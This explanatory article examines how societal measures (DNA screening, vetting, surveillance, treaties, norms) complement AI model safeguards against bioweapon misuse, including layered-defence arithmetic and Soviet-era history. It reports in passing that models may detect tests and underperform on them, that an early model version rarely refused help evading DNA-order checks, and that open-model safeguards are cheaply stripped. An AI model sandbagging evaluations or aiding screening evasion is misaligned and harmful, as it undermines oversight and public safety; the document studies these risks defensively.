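# How society can reduce the misuse of AI for biological weapons, alongside safeguards in the models

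## What societal measures are and what model safeguards leave to them

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin that someone spreads to harm people, animals or crops. Successful attacks have been very rare, largely because few people have both the wish to carry one out and the skill and resources to do it. Since about 2023, governments and biologists have worried that general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, might supply some of the missing skill. Developers respond with model safeguards, which are technical protections in the model or in the service around it. For example, they train models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor what users ask.

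A societal measure is a protection that works outside the model and its service. Examples include a law on who may keep anthrax, a DNA supplier's check on a new customer, a profession's taboo on weapons work, and a landlord's call to the police about a strange laboratory in the garage. Many of these protections existed before chatbots, and AI developers now openly count on them. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, proposed a policy framework to governments with one part on developers' duties and the other on how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

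### From intent to harm

Reviews of the subject break an attack into stages. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) lists information gathering, design, procurement, synthesis, testing, scale-up and release. To examine what society can do, it helps to add intent at the start and the public response at the end, and to group the rest under knowledge, materials and laboratory work.

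Nearly everyone lacks the intent to use biological weapons. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the biosecurity researcher David Manheim remarks in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and those who do rarely have deep biological expertise. Norms, criminal law and the people around a would-be attacker can influence intent, while model safeguards hardly affect it.

Model safeguards mainly limit access to knowledge, since chatbots supply information. Motivated groups do ask chatbots for dangerous information. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram militants who used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices.

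Governments and suppliers can restrict access to materials. In the United States, anyone who holds a select agent (a pathogen or toxin on a federal list) has to register. Many DNA suppliers screen orders, and export controls cover some organisms and equipment. Laboratory work then requires premises, time and skilled people, so vetting staff can help prevent misuse, as can colleagues who notice an experiment that nobody can explain.

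Even states have struggled with the steps that follow. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review from the University of Birmingham, reports that Second World War programs often failed because of problems with the choice of strain, production at scale, or stability and dispersal in the field. Police and intelligence services have their last chance to prevent an attack before the agent is released. After that, the number of victims depends on early-detection networks, contact tracing, quarantine and stockpiles of medicines. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organizations helped to guide, counts all of these as societal resilience.

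How much AI changes this depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI does provide uplift, mostly on digital tasks, and they assess it separately for each type of actor. A lone attacker gains information and troubleshooting help but still has to do the physical work. An organized group can pool skills to put the same information into practice. States gain proportionally less because they are already highly capable, though a small gain may matter more in their hands.

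The main obstacle for the lone attacker is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and from colleagues, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Some of this knowledge may now be available as text. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own fields scored 22.1%. However, answering a question about a failed experiment still falls well short of fixing the experiment. In a randomized laboratory trial, novices with access to mid-2025 models did not do significantly better than novices without access.

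### What developers build into their models

In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, published its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations*, which sorts safeguards by where they act. Model-level safeguards change the model's own parameters. System-level safeguards monitor, filter or restrict a model's inputs and outputs without altering the model. Societal-level safeguards act outside both, through physical controls, supply chains, regulation and cooperation between organizations.

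Developers can filter dangerous material out of a model's training data, try to remove specific knowledge afterwards ("unlearning"), and train the model to refuse. Refusal training changes the model's behavior but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a user who finds the right wording may still reach it. Developers therefore add classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones, and monitor accounts over time for suspicious patterns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reserve some advanced capabilities for users they have vetted, The Irish Times reports. These safeguards hinder legitimate science too, because a filter strict enough to stop a weapons-maker will also stop some vaccine researchers.

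Independent tests show that one technical level can make up for a fault in the other. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, examined OpenAI's flagship model before its launch in November 2026. An early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading the checks on DNA orders, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the outer level worked even while the inner one was faulty. A good result at launch may not last, however, because a model's refusals can change after the tests are over. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models on 542 biology prompts that experts sorted by risk. Most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but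 one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the benign prompts to answering 57%, a change that biologists presumably welcomed.

### Where the leading models stand

Developers decide how much protection a model needs by testing it against capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development. In biology, High means that a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", according to the *GPT-5* system card, the safety document that accompanied the model's release.

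OpenAI first used the High label in July 2025 for a product that could browse the web and run code. It said in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no definitive evidence and was acting as a precaution. A year later, it treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High, including the low-cost ones (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI used firmer wording for GPT-6.2, which it released on November 17, 2026 in two versions, Astra and the lighter Sol. It "determined" that both meet the High threshold, according to a passage from the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neither has the Critical label in biology, though the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for it.

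It is harder to say how close the models are to Critical. Thezvi notes slightly lower scores than before on the High-level tests and a small net gain on the Critical-level ones. He doubts that the models deserve the Critical label but is not very confident, partly because a model may underperform on a test it recognizes. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. OpenAI also gave two experts in pandemic science a version of Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces their verdict that it was weak at combining known biology into new threats.

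Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 because it could not rule out that further testing would show dangerous capability, and that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think became Google DeepMind's first model to set off an early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk. By September 2026 Anthropic was also concerned about misuse by trained scientists. It said that Opus 4 and models of its generation could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, but that newer ones handle far more complex science and have stricter rules, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. It is hard to design a refusal policy for skilled users because their harmful and legitimate requests can look identical.

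### What the safeguards do not reach

All of this applies only to models that a developer still controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Its safeguards are also much easier to remove. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. If that gap persists, open models will soon have the abilities that closed models now guard with classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that its members' safeguards on proprietary models may become obsolete once others train equally capable models without any.

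Biological design tools pose a separate problem. Developers train these AI models on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Most work with sequences and structures, and cannot assess a user's purpose or decline a request. Chan and colleagues argue that controls outside the model must therefore provide most of the protection against misuse of such tools. One survey they cite counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. It rated about 13 of those 57 (23%) as having high misuse potential, and about eight of those 13 (61.5%) were fully open source. Another survey, cited by Bengio and colleagues, found some form of safeguard in only 3% of 375 biological tools.

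An insider has a laboratory, a legitimate reason to order materials, and colleagues who trust them. Such a person may never need a chatbot's help and may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider.

### Measures outside the model

For these cases the Frontier Model Forum lists six societal measures and is candid about the flaws in each.

| Measure | How it works | Weakness the Forum admits |
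|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Sellers of custom-made DNA and RNA check the sequence and the customer | Databases of dangerous sequences have gaps, and not every seller screens |
| Customer checks by other suppliers | Sellers of specialized equipment and compilers of sensitive biological databases verify who is asking | Impostors can pass, standards differ between countries, and honest researchers bear costs |
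| Vetting of insiders | Employers screen people before giving them access to dangerous pathogens or high-containment laboratories | Vetting may not predict later intent, and it can miss visitors and outside collaborators |
| Oversight of automated laboratories | Regulators license or audit "cloud labs" and similar automated platforms | Rules lag behind the technology, and illicit users may look for unregulated platforms |
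| Export controls | Governments restrict transfers of pathogens, equipment and technical data abroad | Expertise is very hard to control, and goods that stay within a country fall outside the rules |
| Information sharing | Companies and agencies exchange warnings through trusted channels | Trust is slow to build, and privacy law and commercial secrecy get in the way |

The first row is out of date. In July 2025 the Forum wrote that no law required screening. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House issued a policy on November 5, 2026 that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The policy covers only these publicly funded buyers, and a later administration could withdraw it. The Service also finds no overarching US biosecurity law with enforceable penalties beyond the rules on select agents. The rest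 is a mixture of narrower laws, guidance and self-governance.

The Forum's list is also narrower than the idea of a societal measure, because it includes only measures that AI developers might help to strengthen. It therefore leans towards supply chains and access. A fuller account has four kinds of measure: public awareness, institutions, professional norms and oversight. Public awareness covers what ordinary people, journalists and local officials know and whether they report what they see. Institutions are the treaties and permanent bodies that work on prevention or response, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, and Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain set up the lab in 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Professional norms are what scientists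 expect of themselves and one another, through training, codes of conduct and peer pressure. Oversight means rules on matters such as research, pathogens or DNA orders, with somebody to check compliance. It applies especially to dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results or materials could also be used to cause harm. The four overlap in practice, since a duty to report achieves little in a laboratory where nobody is willing to report a colleague.

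### Why nobody can count prevented attacks

Societal measures can't be judged by the number of attacks they have stopped, because no such number exists. Attacks are so rare that a decade without one is almost no evidence about whether the rules in force worked, and a person who considers an attack and gives up leaves no record. Even a visible refusal does not establish that the person refused meant harm. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning activity in 30 days of use, but could not be certain whether the people behind them meant harm.

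Secrecy makes much of the remaining evidence unavailable. Governments classify intelligence about weapons programs, and researchers who study how far AI helps with weapons work risk breaching security laws or treaties, so they often test harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Publishing true information can also create risks, known as information hazards. OpenAI withheld the specific findings of its exercise with the two pandemic experts for that reason, so outsiders have only the overall verdict. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that measures to build societal resilience work in an AI context. That reflects how little anyone has been able to measure, and it doesn't show that the measures fail.

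Researchers use several kinds of evidence in place of the missing count. Historians reconstruct past weapons programs and attacks and can sometimes identify what held people back, though they have few cases and incomplete archives. Court files and inspection reports show how plots and illicit laboratories were discovered, but omit those that never were. Surveys and experiments measure whether training or peer pressure changes what scientists do, nearly always among people with no wish to build a weapon. Comparisons of research before and after a new rule can show how much work was lost or delayed more readily than they can show the rule's benefits. Investigators also place test orders with DNA suppliers and count how many go through, which comes closest to a direct measurement but covers only one stage. Laboratory trials and expert forecasts estimate how much AI adds to an attacker's chances,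 and how much a given protection might reduce them. AI companies' logs record what real users ask, but only for models that a company still controls.

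## Why several layers may protect better than one, and when they do not

There is no count of prevented attacks, so the case for adding societal measures to model safeguards has to begin with the theory of layered defense, also called defense in depth. Planners place several imperfect protections at different steps, so that an attempt must get past all of them. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for applying this approach to AI and biology.

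Several layers may protect better than one because different protections fail in different ways. Refusal training and checks on DNA orders cover separate parts of an attack, so a prompt that defeats the model should not help an attacker get past the supplier. Layers also help when developers misjudge a model's risk. Developers choose safeguards based on capability tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. A supplier who checks every customer gives the same protection even if the developer has made this mistake.

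The Forum also points to the spread of capabilities to models without safeguards. Protections outside the models, such as a lock on a laboratory door, work the same way whichever model an intruder consulted. Finally, current techniques have limits. For example, refusal training is less robust once users can download a model or fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples).

These are good reasons to want more than one layer. How much each extra layer adds depends on whether the layers fail independently of one another, as the Forum assumes they do.

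### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a model safeguard misses 20% of attempts at misuse, and a supplier's check also misses 20%. If the failures are independent, the check misses a fifth of the attempts that get past the safeguard, so 4% of all attempts get past both. But suppose skilled attackers make 20% of the attempts and can beat both layers, while everyone else fails at both. Each layer tested alone still misses 20%, but the two together also miss 20%, so the second layer adds no protection.

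In most real cases, the layers' failures are probably partly correlated. If two layers each miss a share *p* of attempts, the share that passes both is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.5, 12% of attempts get through, three times the 4% that would if the failures were independent.

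Failures can be correlated simply because attackers differ in skill, even if no one beats the layers every time. If a skilled tenth of attackers get past any given layer 80% of the time, and the rest about 13% of the time, the average is still 20%. Even when each attacker's success at one layer doesn't change their chance at the next, 8% of attempts pass two layers, rather than the 4% expected if all attackers were equally skilled. The skilled tenth make four out of five of those successful attempts.

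| Who gets through | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same 20% chance at each layer | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| A skilled tenth has an 80% chance at each layer, the rest about 13% | 20% | 8% | 5.3% |
| The same fifth beats every layer | 20% | 20% | 20% |

With equal attackers, the third layer removes four-fifths of the remaining risk, but in the mixed case it removes only a third. All these percentages are illustrative. The difference between the two cases means that nobody can calculate the combined protection of two layers from their separate success rates, however carefully measured. Somebody has to run the same attempts against both layers and see which ones get past both.

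### What makes protections fail together

The most obvious reason several layers might fail together is that the attacker has ample resources. In *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview published by the US research institute RAND, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but will not, by themselves, slow a sophisticated state with a weapons program. Such a state has its own scientists and laboratories. It can do without chatbots and commercial suppliers, so controls on access to knowledge and to materials both fail.

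An insider's good standing has a similar effect. A job at a respected institute may satisfy an AI company's program for vetted users, a supplier's customer check and the insider's colleagues, in which case all three protections depend on the same fact. This is a problem for any strategy that relies heavily on verifying legitimate users, because each new check of that kind adds less protection against people who already have credentials than against outsiders.

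Protections can also share a component. If ten DNA suppliers check orders against the same database of dangerous sequences, any gap in the database affects all ten.

AI can also make layers fail together. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast with Guerra, separates three dangers: models that help people acquire known weapons, models that help design new ones, and models that help people get around biosecurity controls. In the last case, the failure of a model safeguard weakens the next layer. Suppose the model safeguard misses 20% of attempts, and the DNA supplier's check misses 20% of unaided attempts but 50% of those made with a model's help. Then 10% of attempts get past both layers (0.2 × 0.5), while a planner who assumed the layers were independent would have expected 4% (0.2 × 0.2). The refusals that OpenAI restored in GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's tests therefore also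 protect DNA suppliers' checks.

Planners should therefore look for layers that depend on different things. Monitoring sewage for pathogens, for instance, does not depend on who made a virus or what credentials they held. Its effectiveness still depends partly on the attacker's skill, since a very capable attacker might build something missing from the monitoring system's records.

### How attackers go around a layer

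Failure rates multiply together only when an attacker has to pass every layer. When an attacker can choose among several routes, the least protected one matters most. If nine chatbots fail to refuse 5% of dangerous requests and a tenth refuses nothing, a determined user will end up using the tenth. Uneven screening among DNA suppliers creates the same problem.

One safeguard can weaken others. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outright refusals may encourage malicious users to change their strategy and make their misuse less visible. A user who leaves a monitored service for a downloaded model creates no further records with the company. The Forum therefore suggests that monitoring could complement or replace refusals, and calls for more research on the trade-off.

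Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, ten attempts have about a 34% chance of succeeding at least once, and with unlimited attempts success becomes almost certain. But suppose one failed attempt in four leads to an investigation that stops the attacker for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25), or about 14%, even if the attacker never gives up. If half of the failures lead to such an investigation, the chance drops to about 8%. Blocking an order and reporting it therefore protects much better than blocking it alone.

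Reporting also exploits an attacker's need for secrecy. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog summary of RAND research, relays the conclusion that biology currently favors attackers. Defenders' one advantage is better access to funding, infrastructure and open science, while attackers must work covertly. Cheaper and more widely available biotechnology could erode that advantage.

A single warning sign often looks innocent. Someone may probe several AI models, ask several DNA companies for quotes and buy equipment from separate vendors without any one company seeing enough to worry. These actions form a pattern only when seen together, according to *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, Homeland Security News Wire's summary of RAND's strategy. Detecting that pattern requires a central system for sharing information, which no company or agency can provide alone.

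### The time before a capability spreads

Open-weight models are the clearest way around safeguards on closed ones. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from their spread in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), an essay the Forum cites. She observes that the first developer to reach a new capability spends heavily, but the cost then falls until many others can match it. She argues that stopping this spread for good would take increasingly intrusive control over computing and software. She would rather use the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare society for when anyone can have it.

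*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) calls such preparation "adaptation" and defines it as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability, given how widely it has spread. Some measures avoid the harmful use, some defend against it so that the use causes no initial harm, and some remedy the damage afterwards. The paper's examples are election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also applies easily to biology. Criminal penalties help to avoid an attempt, DNA suppliers' checks defend against it, and medical treatment is a remedy. Society has to keep identifying risks, working out responses and putting them into practice, and the paper calls the capacity to keep doing this as AI changes "resilience".

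The buffer may be short. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. Their estimate covers AI in general, and the gap in biology could be different, but more recent tests by RAND suggest that it isn't large. Guerra's team evaluated several open-weight models for biological risk and found them "quite comparable" to frontier models in capability. Removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. Guerra adds that it is still unclear whether anyone will manage to build safeguards that resist tampering.

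If the general estimate holds, open models had caught up by about July 2026 with the first product OpenAI labeled High in biology, which received that label a year earlier. RAND (2026) warns in the announcement of its strategy that some of the protections it proposes will take years to build, test and implement. If work on those protections begins only when the capability appears, a buffer of less than a year is far too short.

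Toner's argument therefore needs to add that preparation for the slow measures has to start before any model has the capability, on the basis of forecasts. That case is harder to make to a finance ministry. It also faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

### From theory to programs

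Several groups produced lists of priorities in 2026. The most systematic attempt to apply layered defense is RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, published in August with Guerra as lead author. Her team assessed what different types of actor could do at each step from the first idea to a finished weapon. They then examined how far various measures would add friction at the milestones an attacker has to pass. The result was a set of nine measures, which RAND groups as follows:

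- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models, and managed access, which reserves sensitive systems for approved users.
- One expands the screening of products and customers for the biological precursors of a weapon.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
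- Three aim to deter attacks, through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and rapid response to an outbreak.

The mix reflects differences between attackers. RAND expects restrictions on information and materials to disrupt a lone individual with few resources. Against a state or a well-funded group, it puts more weight on raising the cost of an attack and the odds of getting caught. This is sensible because the same resources defeat several access controls at once. One of the nine, safeguards for open models, looks fragile because it depends on tamper resistance that Guerra doubts anyone can achieve.

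The strategy's scope also shaped the list. According to the RAND podcast, the team concentrated on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. The nearest modern comparison is the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million people. Early warning and outbreak response are well suited to a contagious disease on that scale. They would help less against a toxin that kills a few dozen people in an afternoon, and such an attack requires far less skill.

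An earlier list, published in January 2026, leans much more towards technology. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use*, collected existing proposals, arranged them by the steps in creating a biological threat, and rated each by projected feasibility and impact. They settled on seven priorities containing twelve individual measures. Five of the twelve are ways of removing dangerous knowledge from models. The other priorities are:

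- filters on what goes into and comes out of biological design tools
- AI agents that work on biosecurity
- "bug bounties", which pay outsiders who report safety flaws
- enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment
- better disease surveillance and attribution
- inspection of design records before a company makes the DNA

The ratings are projections, so a high place on the list means that the team expects a measure to work.

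Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 differs in that it comes from a developer, and developers have an obvious interest in sharing the burden of preventing misuse with the rest of society. That interest does not weaken the argument that societal measures are the only protection against models without safeguards.

The most ambitious agenda, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls on the US government to require much of what is now voluntary. It recommends mandatory biosecurity tests before the release of high-risk AI systems, mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, customer checks for benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory), and safety rules for all laboratories in proportion to their risk. To ease the burden on companies, it also proposes tax credits, preference in government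 purchasing and some protection from liability for those that submit to independent audits.

All of these programs keep model safeguards, and the three with detailed lists of measures add controls on materials, better disease surveillance and better attribution. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former senior US policymakers, does the same in the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, which calls for investment in surveillance, forensics, medicines, model evaluation and adaptable DNA screening. The groups overlap, which makes their agreement somewhat less impressive. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, for example, is an author of both the RAND strategy and the January list.

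The Belfer and RAND recommendations differ mainly on what should be compulsory and how widely the measures must apply. Belfer's rest on US federal law and funding, whereas RAND finds that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. A company or customer can move to a country with looser rules, which is the weakest-route problem on an international scale.

The more serious omission is the role people can play in preventing misuse. None of RAND's nine measures, the seven January priorities or the Belfer Center's main recommendations on prevention sets out to strengthen professional norms, train scientists to recognize misuse or encourage the public to report what they see. This leaves a gap where the other layers are most likely to fail together. An insider with the right credentials can pass every identity check, but a colleague could still question that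 person's weekend experiments, because the colleague is judging conduct rather than credentials.

### Whether preparedness deters

RAND and the Belfer Center both claim that vaccines and disease surveillance can discourage an attack, as well as limit the damage if prevention fails.

Strategists usually distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which makes an attack unlikely to succeed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider both increasingly insufficient now that more actors can acquire biological capabilities. Their alternative, deterrence by resilience, aims to reduce an adversary's confidence that an attack will succeed, spread or bring any strategic advantage. It is arguably a broader version of denial that covers the consequences of an attack as well as the attack itself.

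In a simple model of how the layers are meant to work, a calculating attacker goes ahead if *p* × *G* is greater than *C* + *q* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that the attack works, *G* is what the attacker gains from it, *C* is the effort and expense of trying, *q* is the chance of being identified and *L* is the penalty. Screening lowers *p* and raises *C*. Quick detection and effective medicines reduce *G*, since an outbreak that ends in a week achieves little. Attribution raises *q*, and if *q* is zero, even a severe penalty does not deter the attacker.

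Attribution is especially important because a biological attack can pass for a natural outbreak. A workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports a widespread expectation that any use of biological agents would be covert. Timely detection and attribution are therefore central to deterrence. In the workshop's view, the technologies are largely available, but nobody has yet combined them into a layered system. The Belfer recommendations are an attempt to do that. They include nationwide wastewater monitoring, paid for over several years by a dedicated trust fund. The monitoring would sequence all the genetic material in a sample, so it could detect unknown pathogens. The recommendations would also turn FELIX, a US intelligence research program on detecting signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent service.

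The model's weakness is its assumption that attackers weigh gains against losses. A government that wants an advantage over a rival has something to lose and probably reasons in roughly this way. For a person who wants as many deaths as possible and does not expect to survive, *L* is close to zero. A group that mainly wants panic could count even a small, quickly contained outbreak as a success. Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. Even excellent surveillance does not deter attackers who have never heard of it, but a detailed public account of it may show them where the gaps are.

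There is no direct evidence on whether preparedness deters attackers, but deterrence is not the only argument for it. Monitoring and medicines also help against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents, so a government that invests in them benefits even if they deter no one. This overlap is one reason to map policies against both deliberate and accidental releases, as CSET, a Georgetown University research center, has done.

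### What the layers cost

Other layers have no such second use, and some of them hinder science. RAND recommends controlling access to some of the tools and data behind recent medical advances, but Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* points out that restricting what is now public could slow research. Guerra's answer is tiered access, in which most data stay open and only approved scientists can use the most dangerous sets. Human genome data, which researchers can obtain under privacy rules, are a precedent. But biology has many more open datasets than organizations to control access to them, and a graduate student in a country without a recognized approval scheme may have to wait.

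Small errors add up across layers. If each of five checks wrongly stops or delays 1% of honest researchers, and the errors are independent, nearly 5% of them are stopped or delayed at least once. In monitoring, false alarms can far outnumber true ones because attackers are so rare. If ten of a million users are dangerous, a monitor that flags 80% of the dangerous users and one in a thousand honest users produces eight true alarms and about a thousand false ones.

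Combining signals can greatly reduce false alarms. If investigators act only when two independent monitors both raise an alarm, they can expect about one false alarm and six true ones. They miss two more attackers than before, but they can investigate seven cases properly, which would be impossible with a thousand. This is the statistical case for RAND's shared warning system. It again assumes that the monitors' errors are independent. A vaccine researcher whose questions look alarming to an AI company may well place orders that look alarming to a DNA supplier, in which case both monitors would raise false alarms about the same person.

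Such a system would also reduce privacy. The Frontier Model Forum already finds it hard to define abusive patterns of use without intruding on users or flagging harmless research. A central system would intrude further by linking what people ask a chatbot to what they buy and which DNA they order. Its operator would hold a detailed record of unpublished research at many competing companies, which would attract spies.

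Multiple layers can also give false reassurance. A planner who believes that 4% of attempts get through, when the true figure is 20%, is wrong by a factor of five and may cut back on other protections as a result. A layer can also be planned but not in operation. The January list gave priority to checking design records before DNA synthesis. In June, *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to do this, using cryptographic records that reveal any later alteration. It judged the technical components mature. The larger obstacles were the lack of an organization to run the shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and institutions' limited capacity to review the records and act on them.

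RAND describes existing safeguards as fragmented across companies, governments and countries. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence that societal measures work against AI misuse. Some of the people designing the layers have begun to address this lack of evidence. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a January workshop where 22 participants, convened by RAND and its partner Helena, developed protective measures and identified how each might fail. In May, 15 experts met to turn the results into plans. According to RAND, their tasks included finding metrics for judging later whether a measure had succeeded.

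## What past weapons programs and attacks show about norms and institutions

States and terrorist groups tried to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed, and their attempts provide some of the evidence that research on AI misuse still lacks. Three cases are especially well documented: the Soviet Union's secret weapons program, the failed efforts of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001.

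### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, retain or transfer biological weapons. For more than 20 years after governments signed it in 1972, it was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, according to slides from the University of Maryland (2013). The older Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of biological weapons but not their development. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* describes how the Soviet Union ratified the protocol in 1928 and still pursued an offensive program.

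The main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, its lack of inspectors, dates from its negotiation. Leitenberg (2014) describes that negotiation in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a statement to the US Congress summarizing the history he wrote with the biologist Raymond Zilinskas. Britain proposed the treaty after giving up its own biological weapons. The British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions before the convention took effect in 1975.

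By then the Soviet Union was already breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program. It grew to include 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under Biopreparat, an organization that was civilian in name only. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons program.

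Professional norms did not stop the Soviet biological weapons program. Leitenberg says a small group of senior figures in the Soviet Academy of Sciences helped keep it going, along with military officers and arms-industry officials. These scientists promoted weapons work even though they had more standing than almost anyone to object to it.

American openness also helped the Soviet program, an early example of an information hazard. US defense officials had been extremely careless about publishing technical details. Leitenberg finds that virtually every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the US program, which President Nixon had ended in 1969.

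The United States may also have weakened the treaty in advance by deceiving the Soviet Union. Until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence false reports that a secret American program was continuing. A government that cannot inspect its rivals has little except rumor to go on, so these reports could have persuaded Soviet leaders that everyone was cheating. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and weapons scientists and concluded that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it. He still considers the leadership's motives an open question.

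### What the defectors achieved

Without inspectors, the outside world depended on defectors for information about the Soviet program. In October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek and others followed. Most people still knew nothing of this. A British newspaper first named Pasechnik in 1994, according to Zilinskas, and Russian scientists who had stayed also began to talk about their work.

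The British and American governments acted on what Pasechnik told them, but with little success. Leitenberg records that they protested jointly in March 1990 and approached Soviet leaders up to fifteen more times by July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it existed and promised to abolish it, but left the military officials responsible for it in their posts. After more defections, Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors. Talks on how to arrange the visits collapsed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

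Money and jobs worked better than protests. US and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, and in return foreign experts could see what happened there. Leitenberg reports that virtually no weapons expertise or material appears to have spread from the Soviet program to other countries. But a secret sale would be hard to detect, and NTI notes that analysts still worry that other countries could recruit former weapons scientists.

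### Whether the norm restrained other states

The Soviet case shows that a determined government could ignore the Biological Weapons Convention for decades. It is much harder to establish whether the convention restrained anyone else. The United States and Britain gave up their weapons before the convention existed, so it cannot have caused those decisions, though it may have made them harder to reverse. Most other members have no known program, but many of them may never have wanted one. To demonstrate restraint, a historian would need records of a government that seriously considered these weapons and rejected them because of the norm, and governments have little reason to publish such records.

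Soviet secrecy is some indirect evidence that the norm mattered. A government that did not care about the norm would have had less need to lie about breaking it, and Gorbachev kept lying when he badly needed Western goodwill. But armies also hide weapons for military reasons, so secrecy alone does not prove much. The convention probably made exposure more politically damaging but, without inspections, did little to make it more likely.

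### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed

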